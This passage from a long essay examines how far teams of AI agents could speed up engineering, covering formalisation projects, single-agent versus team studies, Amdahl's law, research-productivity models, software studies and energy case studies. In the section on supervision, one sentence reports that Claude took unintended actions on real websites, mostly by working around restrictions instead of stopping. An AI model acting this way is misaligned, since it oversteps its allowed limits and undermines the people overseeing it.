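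| Project | Agents | Time | Cost | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | $20,000 | 100,000 |
| Combinatorics textbook | 30,000 short runs | 1 week | $100,000 | 130,000 |
| Bandit algorithms textbook | 6 | 13 days | $400 | 151,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | dozens | 11 days | $300,000 for output alone | 13 million |

In the third project, which Chen and colleagues report from Prove2Me, contributors used newer models on two ordinary monthly subscriptions. Their six agents wrote more code than Meta's 30,000 runs. Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled experiment, since the books and the models differ and a flat subscription isn't comparable with a price per token. Even so, team size is a poor guide to how much a team gets done. In another small project, agents on three personal subscriptions formalised a well-known theorem about sums of three primes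 in three days.

The company Axiom Math has used agents to formalise even longer texts. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company's agents turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. The staff imposed only a loose hierarchy, and the agents worked out for themselves which tasks they could do in parallel. In October 2026, Axiom announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had taken 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, though most were minor.

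Google (2026) announced that teams of agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash, working for hours or days at a time, had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The teams also built a processor simulator from scratch, which is the closest of all these projects to engineering. Its timing is within 0.71% of the real hardware's, and it can start up a small operating system.

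### One agent against several

One agent could hardly have formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. But most jobs are much smaller, and an employer will want to know whether several agents do them better than one agent with the same budget.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, December 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, in 180 combinations of model, team and task, with the same tools and token budgets for all. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. Its members could research revenue, costs and the market separately, and the coordinator could then combine their findings. On a planning task from the game *Minecraft*, in which each step changes the materials left for the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Because the token budget was fixed, tokens spent on messages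 between agents weren't available for thinking about the problem.

Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks alone, presumably because that left less for other agents to improve. This doesn't show that better models will make teams obsolete, since the models date from 2025 and every task was small enough for one agent to attempt. Projects like Fermat need a team because the work would take one agent too long. Errors are a more general concern. By the researchers' measure, agents that worked separately and never checked each other's results amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold under a coordinator.

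In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) ran similar comparisons with newer models. A single GPT-6 Astra agent made seven programs for AI chips 6.3 times faster on average, and a team of Astra agents under a leader made them 8.6 times faster. On the chip programs, each team member had as much time as the single agent, so some of the team's gain came from using more computing power. On a test of computer tasks, the team's advantage was only 2.2 percentage points.

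The researchers then tried three ways of organising four agents. The agents worked independently, shared their findings, or shared their findings and also had different specialities. Sharing alone helped Astra on all four programs, but it made the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna's programs slower in two of the three cases where Luna produced a working one. One of Luna's programs took 11.9 milliseconds when the agents worked independently, 15.6 when they shared findings, and 10.5 when they also had specialities. Combining sharing with specialities gave the fastest program in all seven cases, although the researchers didn't repeat the runs, so the smaller differences may be chance.

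Zhou and colleagues suggest two reasons why sharing findings can backfire. A finding that holds for one design may mislead an agent working on another, and wide sharing tends to make all the agents explore the same ideas. Giving copies of one model different specialities is an easy way to make them less alike, and may help more than adding copies.

A team of agents can also be cheaper than a single agent. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Claude Fable 5 was tested on web research with Fable 5 making only the plan and the cheaper Sonnet 5 doing the searching. The team reached 96% of the performance of Fable 5 alone at 46% of the cost.

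### What the successes have in common

In the large projects, people could state the goal exactly before the agents started. The formalisers also had a written proof to follow, but a written proof can't be essential, because Google's agents solved precisely stated problems that nobody had solved before.

The work also divided into pieces with fixed boundaries, and a program, Lean, could check each piece with little computing power. Lean will reject every proof that depends on a mistaken belief, even if a million copies of a model share that belief.

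Some jobs that lack these features can be given them. The work of compiling Linux couldn't be divided among agents until Carlini thought of mixing in files from another compiler, and the Fermat agents made little progress until they had the graph. Both are examples of what Trammell calls parallelization technology, and people devised both after watching a team get stuck.

Nobody has measured how much engineering work has these features. Software and digital chip design have them more often than most fields, and chip engineers already use formal verification to confirm that a design works. Mechanical engineering has them less consistently. A heat pump's control program can have an exact specification and thousands of automatic tests. A fan blade has a clear target and an imperfect simulator to check it. But the manufacturer also has to decide how much noise customers will accept for a lower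 price, and no program can check that decision.

Engineering is also harder to divide than mathematics. A theorem that uses a lemma depends only on the lemma's statement, so any valid proof of the lemma will do. Physical parts, however, affect each other in ways that their specifications leave out. A compressor can meet every written requirement and still vibrate at a frequency that cracks a pipe that another team designed. Engineers can add a limit on vibration once they know about the problem, but they can't list every such interaction in advance. Most engineering projects probably include some work that would suit a large team of agents, but few consist entirely of such work.

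### The cost of supervision

Even in mathematics, people have to check that the agents proved the right thing. Lean checks that a proof fits its formal statement, but not whether the statement means what the mathematician intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to the original. Prove2Me helps by having a separate agent, which sees only the Lean code, translate each key statement back into ordinary mathematics. A person then compares the translation with the source.

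The amount of human checking therefore depends on how many statements matter in themselves, rather than on how much work the agents do. The Fermat proof had one such statement, a single line out of 13 million. The textbook had 340 targets, and the researchers checked only a sample of the important ones by hand. A power station's specification has many thousands of requirements, and a mistake in any of them could matter.

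The automatic checker can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a short, invalid proof of the theorem. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Anthropic's proof is still very probably sound, because a second checker, written independently in another programming language, accepted every part of it, and Buzzard looked for signs that it exploited a bug like this and found none.

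Without an automatic check that people trust, review quickly becomes the bottleneck. Mathlib, the Lean library, doesn't accept reviews by AI, and it already has about 3,000 proposed changes open, according to The Next Web. If an engineer needs half an hour to review what one copy of an AI agent produces in a day, the engineer can supervise 16 copies in an eight-hour day, and a million copies would need 62,500 engineers.

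Agents can do much of the reviewing cheaply. In Meta's textbook project, they reviewed most changes twice, using only about 6% of all the tokens. But the reviewers were copies of the same model as the agents that wrote the changes, and they also let the wrong definitions through. A firm that relies on such reviewers therefore still has to pay people to check some of their decisions.

Agents that can act outside their own code need people to supervise their actions as well as their output. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

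## What limits engineering besides thinking

Even a well-supervised team of agents can deliver only designs, programs and plans. Building a turbine from its design also takes metal, machinists, test stands, money and a regulator's approval. The argument for cheap artificial engineers rests on the assumption that these requirements hold projects back less than a shortage of people to do the thinking.

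In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy divides what slows down science and engineering into five groups: deep insight, routine mental work such as cleaning data, experiments, infrastructure and capital, and verification, which includes safety certification. AI mainly speeds up insight and routine mental work, though it can help with parts of experiments and verification. How much AI speeds up a whole project depends on how much of the project's time is spent on everything else.

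### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl considered how much faster a program can run if extra processors speed up only part of it. The same formula works for any project. If a share *f* of the time goes on work that we can do *S* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S).

In a hypothetical ten-year project to develop a turbine, thinking takes four years, building and testing prototypes takes five, and approval takes one, so *f*, the fraction of the time spent on thinking, is 0.4.

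| Speed of thinking | Length of project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 years | 1.25 |
| 10 times | 6.4 years | 1.56 |
| 100 times | 6.04 years | 1.66 |
| Unlimited | 6 years | 1.67 |

Even if thinking took no time, the project would still take six years. Most of the savings come from making thinking ten times faster, and any further speedup would save less than five more months. These figures overstate the savings because they assume that no tasks overlap. In a real project, designers do some of their thinking while machinists make the parts, and speeding up that thinking saves no time if nobody is waiting for it.

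Duraisamy guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what slows down commercial aviation. Even perfect AI would then speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.4. Manufacturers would still have to run thousands of hours of physical tests, convince regulators and build production lines, and airlines would have to retrain pilots and replace their fleets. Duraisamy's guess for pure mathematics is 90%, which would allow a tenfold speed-up.

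### What cheap thinking can save on

Amdahl's law treats the rest of the project as fixed, but better thinking can also shorten the rest. Suppose each turbine prototype takes a year to build and test and has a 20% chance of passing. The project then needs 1/0.2, or five, prototypes on average, which accounts for the five years. If *p* is the chance of passing, the expected length in years is

4/S + 1/p + 1.

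| | Thinking | Prototypes | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 years | 5 years | 1 year | 10 years |
| Free thinking, 20% pass | 0 | 5 years | 1 year | 6 years |
| Free thinking, 50% pass | 0 | 2 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| Free thinking, all pass | 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 2 years |

If thinking took no time, raising a prototype's chance of passing from 20% to 50% would halve the time that remained. But this requires better predictions of which prototypes will fail, and a million copies of a mind would not provide them if they all had the same wrong idea about turbulence.

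The firm could also spend money to save time. If it built five different prototypes at once, the probability that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. It would need an average of 1.5 rounds instead of five, but would build about seven prototypes instead of five. This assumes that the designs fail independently and that engineers learn nothing between rounds. If they do learn, building prototypes one after another wastes less money than building them at once.

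Simulation is the most obvious way to replace physical tests, but someone has to make the simulator accurate first. Duraisamy points out that AI can forecast the weather well only because researchers first spent more than 50 years developing simulators and combining them with measurements. AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from data that probably took the equivalent of 100,000 years of work by doctoral students to produce. So AI can replace experiments most easily in fields where people have already done many of them.

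Thinking also helps engineers choose their experiments. Suppose one of 64 joints in a cooling circuit leaks. Checking them one at a time takes about 32 tests on average, whereas sealing off half of the remaining joints each time finds the leak in six. No amount of thinking can guarantee finding it in fewer, because a test with two outcomes can't be relied on to rule out more than half of the remaining joints.

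Better designs can also be easier to verify. Amodei argues that drug trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect the benefit. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. The number of cases a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so showing that a heat pump saves 2% of a home's electricity takes about a hundred times as many homes as showing that it saves 20%.

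The other inputs are harder to replace. A designer can find a way to use less copper, but the manufacturer has to buy what the design still needs. Agents can plan the work of welders and fitters and operate a factory's robots, but they can't do the welding themselves. Careful planning may make a production line cheaper, though investors still have to pay for it before it makes anything. Agents could write a permit application in an afternoon and check it against every rule, but they couldn't shorten the three months of public consultation that the law requires. If every firm submitted more applications, the queue might get longer.

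### A model of AI in research

Amdahl's law doesn't allow for a laboratory that responds to cheap AI by spending its money differently. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much progress a fixed research budget can buy when the laboratory divides it in the best way between people and machines. Machines here include microscopes and test rigs as well as AI. The answer depends on three quantities: the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

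progress = k × budget / (γ·mᵇ + (1 − γ)·hᵇ)^(1/b).

- γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that machines do.
- *m* is the cost of a unit of work by machines, which falls as they get more productive.
- *h* is the cost of a unit of work by people.
- *b* equals θ/(θ − 1), where θ (theta) measures the strength of the bottlenecks.
- *k* reflects how easy progress is in the field.

Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and the output of one grows a millionfold. If θ is 1, total output is the ordinary average, which rises from 1 to about 500,000. If θ is −1, total output is the harmonic mean, which rises only to about 2 because the task that didn't improve limits the total.

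Jones thinks a θ of about −1 is realistic. In 2019 he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found values below zero in every field, with a median of around −1. But they studied differences between the people working on a project, so applying the result to machines is an assumption. Jones supports this assumption with an example from economics, his own field. A computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much.

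In the United States and other rich countries, about two thirds of research spending goes on people. If θ is −1 and machines already do half of the tasks, the model gives these results:

| Change in AI | Progress per dollar |
|---|---|
| Unlimited productivity at half the tasks that machines do now | 1.44 times |
| Unlimited productivity at all the tasks that machines do now | 2.25 times |
| Machines take over every human task, but get no more productive | 2.25 times |
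| Unlimited productivity, and machines take over 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| Unlimited productivity, and machines take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

The figure of 2.25 is closely related to Amdahl's law, which Jones identifies as a case where θ is −1. If the machines' third of the work becomes instant and free, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1/(2/3), or 1.5. The laboratory can also use the money it saves on machines to employ 1.5 times as many people. If they do the remaining work 1.5 times as fast, the total speed-up is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The second factor of 1.5 assumes that researchers don't duplicate each other's work, so the true gain would probably be smaller.

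A tenfold acceleration requires machines to take over at least about half of the tasks people do now, however capable they are. If machines take over 60%, they also have to become about 100 times more productive, but if they take over 80%, a tenfold improvement is enough. Making AI able to do more kinds of work therefore matters more than making it very good at the work it already does.

The 225-fold figure assumes that every machine, including the test rigs, becomes infinitely productive. If half of today's machine spending instead goes to equipment and buildings that AI can't improve, that half is a sixth of the whole budget. The remaining human tasks account for another fifteenth, so the limit falls to 1/(1/6 + 1/15)², or about 18 times. Even if people had nothing left to do, the limit would be 36 times. Jones therefore expects far larger gains in pure mathematics or software design than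 in drug development or particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work.

The smaller gains in the table would still matter a great deal. Productivity growth of 1.8% a year makes people about 15 times richer over 150 years. If AI multiplied that rate by 1.44, to 2.6%, they would be almost 50 times richer. For that, AI would have to speed up research in most of the economy, because sectors where progress stayed slow would hold back overall growth, much as slow tasks hold back a research project.

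### Why a century might take ten years

Jones took the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" from Amodei, who uses it to ask how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and how soon. Amodei lists five things that limit those returns:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and materials all take time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
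- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, a far better mind could predict only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from people.** These include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has reduced the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
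- **Physical laws.** For example, a chip becomes unreliable if its makers pack too many transistors into each square centimetre.

Only the physical laws are absolute limits. Amodei expects intelligence to provide ways around the others over time, such as replacing an animal experiment with one in a dish or designing a better instrument.

Allowing for these limits, he guesses that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He thinks intelligence is scarce in biology, since the same few people make many of the major discoveries, often long after they became possible. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes. Many such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time. But he doubts that anyone could make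 a century of progress in one year, because experiments take time and too many of them would have to work on the first attempt.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, derives the same tenfold speed-up from Amdahl's law. If 90% of scientific work is routine and AI makes it almost instant, while the other 10% is a chain of insights that each depend on the one before, the overall speed-up is at most 1/0.1, or 10.

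The agreement is weak evidence. Liang assumes the 90% rather than measuring it, and 80% would give a fivefold speed-up while 95% would give a twentyfold one. The two also disagree about the cause of the limit. Liang thinks it is insight, while Amodei expects AI to supply the insight and experiments to cause the delay. Because laboratories could run many slow experiments at once, Amodei is even open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which a tenfold limit would rule out. Liang also accepts that an AI system thinking a hundred times faster than a person could produce a year's chain of insights in a few days, so the tenfold limit applies only if insights keep coming at human speed.

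The paper's main model is about how much work is left for the people who direct AI agents. It treats a project as *E* decisions, of which a share ν (nu) are novel, meaning that the agent can't guess what the person wants. The person has to make those decisions, and also has to check the agent's output, correct it and split up the work:

human effort = (ν + checking + correcting + splitting) × E.

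Suppose a project involves 10,000 decisions and 10% are novel. If checking each decision takes 5% of the effort of making one, the person must do work equivalent to making 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 decisions, even if nothing needs correcting or splitting up. A project twice as large takes 3,000. Better agents lower the percentages, but doubling the project still doubles the human effort unless both percentages fall to zero.

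Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions, and names ways it could fail. If agents learned a person's preferences during a project, the share of novel decisions would shrink as the work went on. If people can state a goal completely and a program can check the result, as with Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the human effort may not grow at all. Most engineering goals can't be stated completely at the start, because customers discover some of what they want along the way. For example, a customer may not realise that a heat pump has to fit under a window until they see the design. Larger projects have more such surprises.

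### Measurements from software

Software is a good test of whether thinking is what limits engineering, because programmers need no metal or factories and can copy a finished program for almost nothing. If writing code were the bottleneck, speeding it up would increase software output by about the same proportion.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It studied tools that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out whole tasks alone. For each stage of production, the table shows the estimated effect of using all three. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project, which other developers usually review first.

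| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The total number of new apps across four app stores also grew, but total use of new apps did not. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

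The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who were secretly using AI. This matching can't fully rule out that developers adopt AI just as they are about to work harder, so the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect and the other raised commits by about 23%, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside the developer. The decline from one stage to the next is therefore more certain than the exact figures. The figure for releases is the least reliable, since it covers only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI, and counting releases doesn't show whether each one contains more. The researchers also set the effect of fully autonomous agents on releases to zero, because those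 agents can't publish a release themselves.

Demirer and colleagues fitted a formula much like Jones's to the results for the line-completing tools, which help only with writing code. Their fit implies stronger bottlenecks than Jones assumed, equivalent to a θ of −3. With their fitted values, even an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only about 9% if people's effort at the later stages stayed the same. Agents have exceeded that, raising releases by 20%, probably because they also help with some later stages. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer advises companies to put more people on merging, releasing and maintaining software.

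*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 before the goal was set.

AI may not have caused all of that increase. Developers started using it in different months, so He and colleagues could compare the change in each one's output after starting with the change among developers whose use had stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone at once, including the order itself. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026, with most of the gain building up as developers kept using the tools. But the developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, and more productive ones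 may have used it more. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects, of roughly 14% and 18%, which might be due to chance.

Conditions at the company favored AI, because developers could spend as much as they wanted on it and many projects were new. In codebases started since 2022, AI raised output by 44%. In older ones the gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. Few engineering firms start from scratch. They mostly have to fit new parts into existing products and power grids.

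Reviewing soon became the bottleneck. The company's developers submitted about three times as many pull requests as before, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had to handle twice as many. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, so quality probably didn't collapse, but that measure wouldn't show whether the code was slowly becoming harder to maintain. The study by He and colleagues also had no measure of what the extra code achieved for customers.

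A turbine manufacturer could not relax its reviews so easily, because a mistake might destroy the machine or kill someone. In both software studies, though, much of the work that held developers back was itself thinking, such as reviewing code and deciding what users want. Better models may take over more of this work, and newer tools already help with later stages than older ones did. Turbine engineers do the same kinds of work, but they also have to wait a year for each prototype.

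## The argument applied to energy

A million artificial engineers would help most with energy problems that still need a great deal of thought. They would do far more for physicists, who have yet to learn the best way to run a fusion machine, than for a solar farm that can't connect to the grid and may only need a transformer.

### Fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. The fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius, which turns it into a plasma, a gas of charged particles. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that holds the plasma away from its walls with magnetic fields. The plasma can lose its shape within thousandths of a second, so a control system has to adjust the magnets constantly.

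In 2022, Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center showed that a neural network could do this on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne with 19 control coils. Engineers had normally designed separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and had to rework them for each new shape. DeepMind trained a single network by reinforcement learning:

1. The network received readings from a simulated plasma and chose a voltage for every coil.
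2. A scoring rule rewarded it for staying close to the position, shape and current that the physicists had asked for.
3. The training program adjusted the network over a huge number of simulated runs.
4. The researchers then fixed the weights and connected the network to the real machine, where it set the voltages 10,000 times a second.

The network worked on the real machine without further training. It held the plasma in several shapes, and once held two separate plasmas at the same time. But each run lasted only a couple of seconds, and TCV isn't built to produce power. In 2024 a team led from Princeton used related methods on a larger tokamak to predict one type of instability about 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the plasma away from it.

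Plasma control is a nearly ideal problem for cheap computing, because a program can score every attempt and simulated attempts cost almost nothing. But the simulator had to be good enough for what the program learned to work on a real machine, and physicists had spent decades making it that good.

Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. CFS's *With AI alliance, Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next* describes their plan to use DeepMind's program TORAX, which simulates the plasma quickly and replaces a collection of older programs written in several languages. An AI system can use TORAX to search for good combinations of fuel, radio-wave heating and magnet currents before anyone tries them. Later, AI might help control SPARC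 while it runs, for instance by changing the plasma's shape to spread the heat that reaches the walls.

Nobody knows yet how well any of this works on SPARC, because the machine isn't finished. CFS hoped to have it running in 2025, but in October of that year, Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) gave the date as late 2026 or early 2027. Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026) reported that SPARC was nearly complete by the end of September 2026 and that the company's chief scientist, Brandon Sorbom, expected to switch it on in 2027.

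SPARC's main goal is a Q above 1, where Q is the fusion power divided by the power that goes into heating the plasma. Only the National Ignition Facility, a laser machine in California, has achieved this. CFS designed SPARC for a Q above 10 and 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Q doesn't include the electricity that the rest of the plant uses, and SPARC won't generate any. CFS plans to generate electricity with ARC, a 400-megawatt power station in Virginia that it wants to connect to the grid in the early 2030s.

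*Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post on the company's own blog, describes the plan. The operators will start with a weak first plasma and gradually increase the power. They could then run the magnets at full strength with a fairly calm plasma, or use a weaker field with a more intense plasma. DeepMind's search could help them choose between these options.

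However, SPARC was delayed by its magnets rather than its settings. Shankland reports that the physicists who reviewed the early design believed it would pass a Q of 1 if CFS could build the magnets, which rely on a new kind of superconducting tape. The company needed years of simulation, prototypes and tests to show that it could. It demonstrated one type of magnet in 2021 and another in 2024, and by August 2026 it had tested 13 of SPARC's main magnets. CFS has raised $4 billion and deals with more than 1,000 suppliers in over 30 countries. For ARC it has ordered 10,000 kilometres of tape, about twice as much as SPARC contains, and deliveries may not begin for a year or two.

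Better thinking might have saved some of the prototypes, and CFS is doing much of the thinking for its ARC power plant in advance. Proctor (2026), in *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*, reports that the company has published five peer-reviewed papers on the plant's physics. Other questions have to wait for measurements. *AI ignites innovation in fusion*, from ITER, the international fusion project in France, lists four challenges that all fusion projects share, including finding materials that can withstand intense neutron bombardment. Engineers have no neutron source that reproduces the conditions inside a fusion power plant, so even a million materials scientists would have little data to check their predictions against.

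### Materials and batteries

Chemists can combine the elements in far more ways than they could ever try, so a search by computer ought to help a great deal. A program predicts whether a crystal is stable by estimating the energy of its arrangement of atoms and comparing it with the energies of other compounds the same atoms could form. If some mixture of those compounds has lower energy, the crystal will tend to break up into them.

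In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted 2.2 million stable crystals and picked out the 380,000 most promising. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. But the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri went through the list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Predicting that a crystal is stable doesn't show how to make it or whether anyone would want it.

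A robot laboratory can make the compounds. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots mix powders, heat them in a furnace and X-ray the product. Software compares the X-ray pattern with the one expected for the target compound and chooses another recipe if they don't match. The A-Lab's builders reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

A group of chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. In most cases, they thought, the software had misinterpreted the X-ray patterns. The predicted structures had fixed places for each kind of atom, but in real crystals similar metals often swap places at random. The ordered and disordered versions can produce similar X-ray patterns, so the software reported a new, ordered compound where the robots had probably made a known, disordered one. Gerbrand Ceder,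 who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but defended the project as a demonstration of what a laboratory can do by itself.

The robots had mixed and heated powders around the clock as promised, but the automatic check was the weak point. More robots would not have helped, since they would all have used the same faulty analysis. Microsoft's MatterGen, which proposes crystals to match a requested property, had a similar problem. It has designed materials predicted to have a bulk modulus, or resistance to squeezing, above 400 gigapascals. When researchers made one of its less extreme designs, they measured 169 gigapascals against a target of 200, and the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later argued that this compound was also a disordered one known for decades.

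Autonomous laboratories have produced firmer results when the aim was to improve something measurable rather than to find a new compound. In 2025 a team at MIT described a system called CRESt that tried more than 900 recipes for a fuel-cell catalyst in three months and ran 3,500 tests. The best recipe gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. The same year, chemists at North Carolina State University collected at least ten times as much data as before by measuring reactions continuously instead of waiting for each to finish. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design about 36,000 reactions for a robot laboratory, which reduced the cost of making a protein by 40%. These results were firmer because instruments could measure the power or the protein, so nobody had to establish whether anything was new.

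Finding a promising material is often the quick part of developing a battery. Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used 80 hours of computing to narrow 32 million candidates down to 18, and in 2024 they presented a working battery whose electrolyte used up to 70% less lithium. A manufacturer would also need to know how long such a battery lasts. If it must survive one charge a day for 15 years, a laboratory has to charge and drain it about 5,500 times, which takes almost four years at four times a day.

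Prediction can shorten that wait. In 2020 researchers from Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute compared 224 ways of fast-charging a battery. They predicted each battery's lifetime from its first 100 charges and let a program choose what to test next. They finished in 16 days, while running every test to the end would have taken more than 500. But they could make these predictions only because they had already tested similar batteries until the batteries failed. No such records exist for a new chemistry. And after the tests, somebody still has to build a factory that makes millions of identical cells.

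### Nuclear fission

Designing a reactor, licensing it and building it are separate jobs, and a new design doesn't necessarily speed up the other two. US regulators certified the AP1000, a large conventional reactor, in 2006 and approved a revised version in 2011. Builders in Georgia poured the first concrete for two of them in 2013. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost around $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate.

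More engineers might have prevented part of that delay, though. Construction began before the detailed drawings were complete, so workers had to redo some of what they had built. A factory also delivered faulty sections. Agents could have finished the drawings earlier and checked them for clashes. They couldn't have trained the welders, and the United States had built almost no reactors for decades.

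Licensing a nuclear reactor consists almost entirely of thinking and writing. NuScale spent about $500 million and two million working hours on the 12,000-page application for its small reactor. The regulator took about three and a half years to review the technical case and certified the design in January 2023. Since 2025, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft have been developing AI to draft such documents. If AI had done half of NuScale's two million hours, the company would have saved around 500 person-years of work.

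The regulator's staff would still have had to judge whether the reactor was safe. They could use AI too, but people will accept a faster review only if they trust it. A presidential order of May 2025 limits the review of new reactors to 18 months. That deadline may save more time than any drafting tool, although it doesn't alone make the review good.

NuScale's case also shows that a licensed reactor still needs a buyer. Ten months after the certification, the company and a group of Utah utilities cancelled plans for its first power station because the expected price of the electricity had risen too far.

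Buyers have since become easier to find. The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) reports that agreements to supply data centres from small reactors grew from about 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later, but the first projects aren't likely to run until around 2030. So there is no shortage of designs or customers. Cheaper construction would help most. Prometheus, a group of 32 partners led by Idaho National Laboratory, will apply AI to construction, as well as to design, licensing, manufacturing and operation, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026).

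### The grid

Before a new power station can connect to the grid, the grid operator has to study how it will affect the rest of the network. Engineers simulate the flow of electricity with the new station running, then repeat the simulation with each important line or transformer out of service. If any equipment would overload, the station's owner usually has to help pay for an upgrade. Owners often withdraw when they see the bill, and the engineers then have to redo the studies for the projects that were relying on them to share the cost.

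Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,300 gigawatts of power stations and batteries waiting to connect to the grid in the United States at the end of 2024, far more than the country's existing power stations can produce. Projects that started up in recent years had typically waited more than four years after applying, compared with less than two in the early 2000s. Only 13% of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2019 had been built by the end of 2024.

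Grid studies are well suited to computing. One study at MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, took almost two years. Specialised software later reproduced it in ten days, mostly by automating ordinary simulation rather than by using anything like a human-equivalent mind. GridFM 2.0, a project led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, aims to simulate up to a billion situations in 24 hours. A network with 10,000 lines has about 50 million pairs of lines that could fail together, so a billion simulations would cover every pair under 20 combinations of weather and demand.

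Faster studies could also reduce the number of speculative applications in the queue. Developers now apply for several sites because they don't know which will be cheap to connect. If they could get a reliable answer in a week, most of the hopeless applications might never enter the queue, although a faster and cheaper process could also attract more of them.

After the study, somebody has to build the upgrade. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that renewable power projects usually take one to five years, while transmission lines can take three to five times as long. A new line needs scarce transformers, as well as land and permits across many districts. Agents could plan a better route and answer objections, but they couldn't make a landowner agree.

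AI can also help existing power lines carry more electricity. A line's safe limit depends on how hot it gets, so it can carry more on a cold, windy day. Operators traditionally assume bad conditions, but sensors and forecasts let them use the real limit hour by hour. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes these methods as important because they can postpone expensive new lines. But in the agency's survey of energy companies, the biggest barrier to using AI was a lack of digital skills. Cheap AI workers might relieve that shortage. Missing data would be harder for them to overcome, since policies to make electricity data open cover only 10% of the world's consumption.

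### The Genesis Mission

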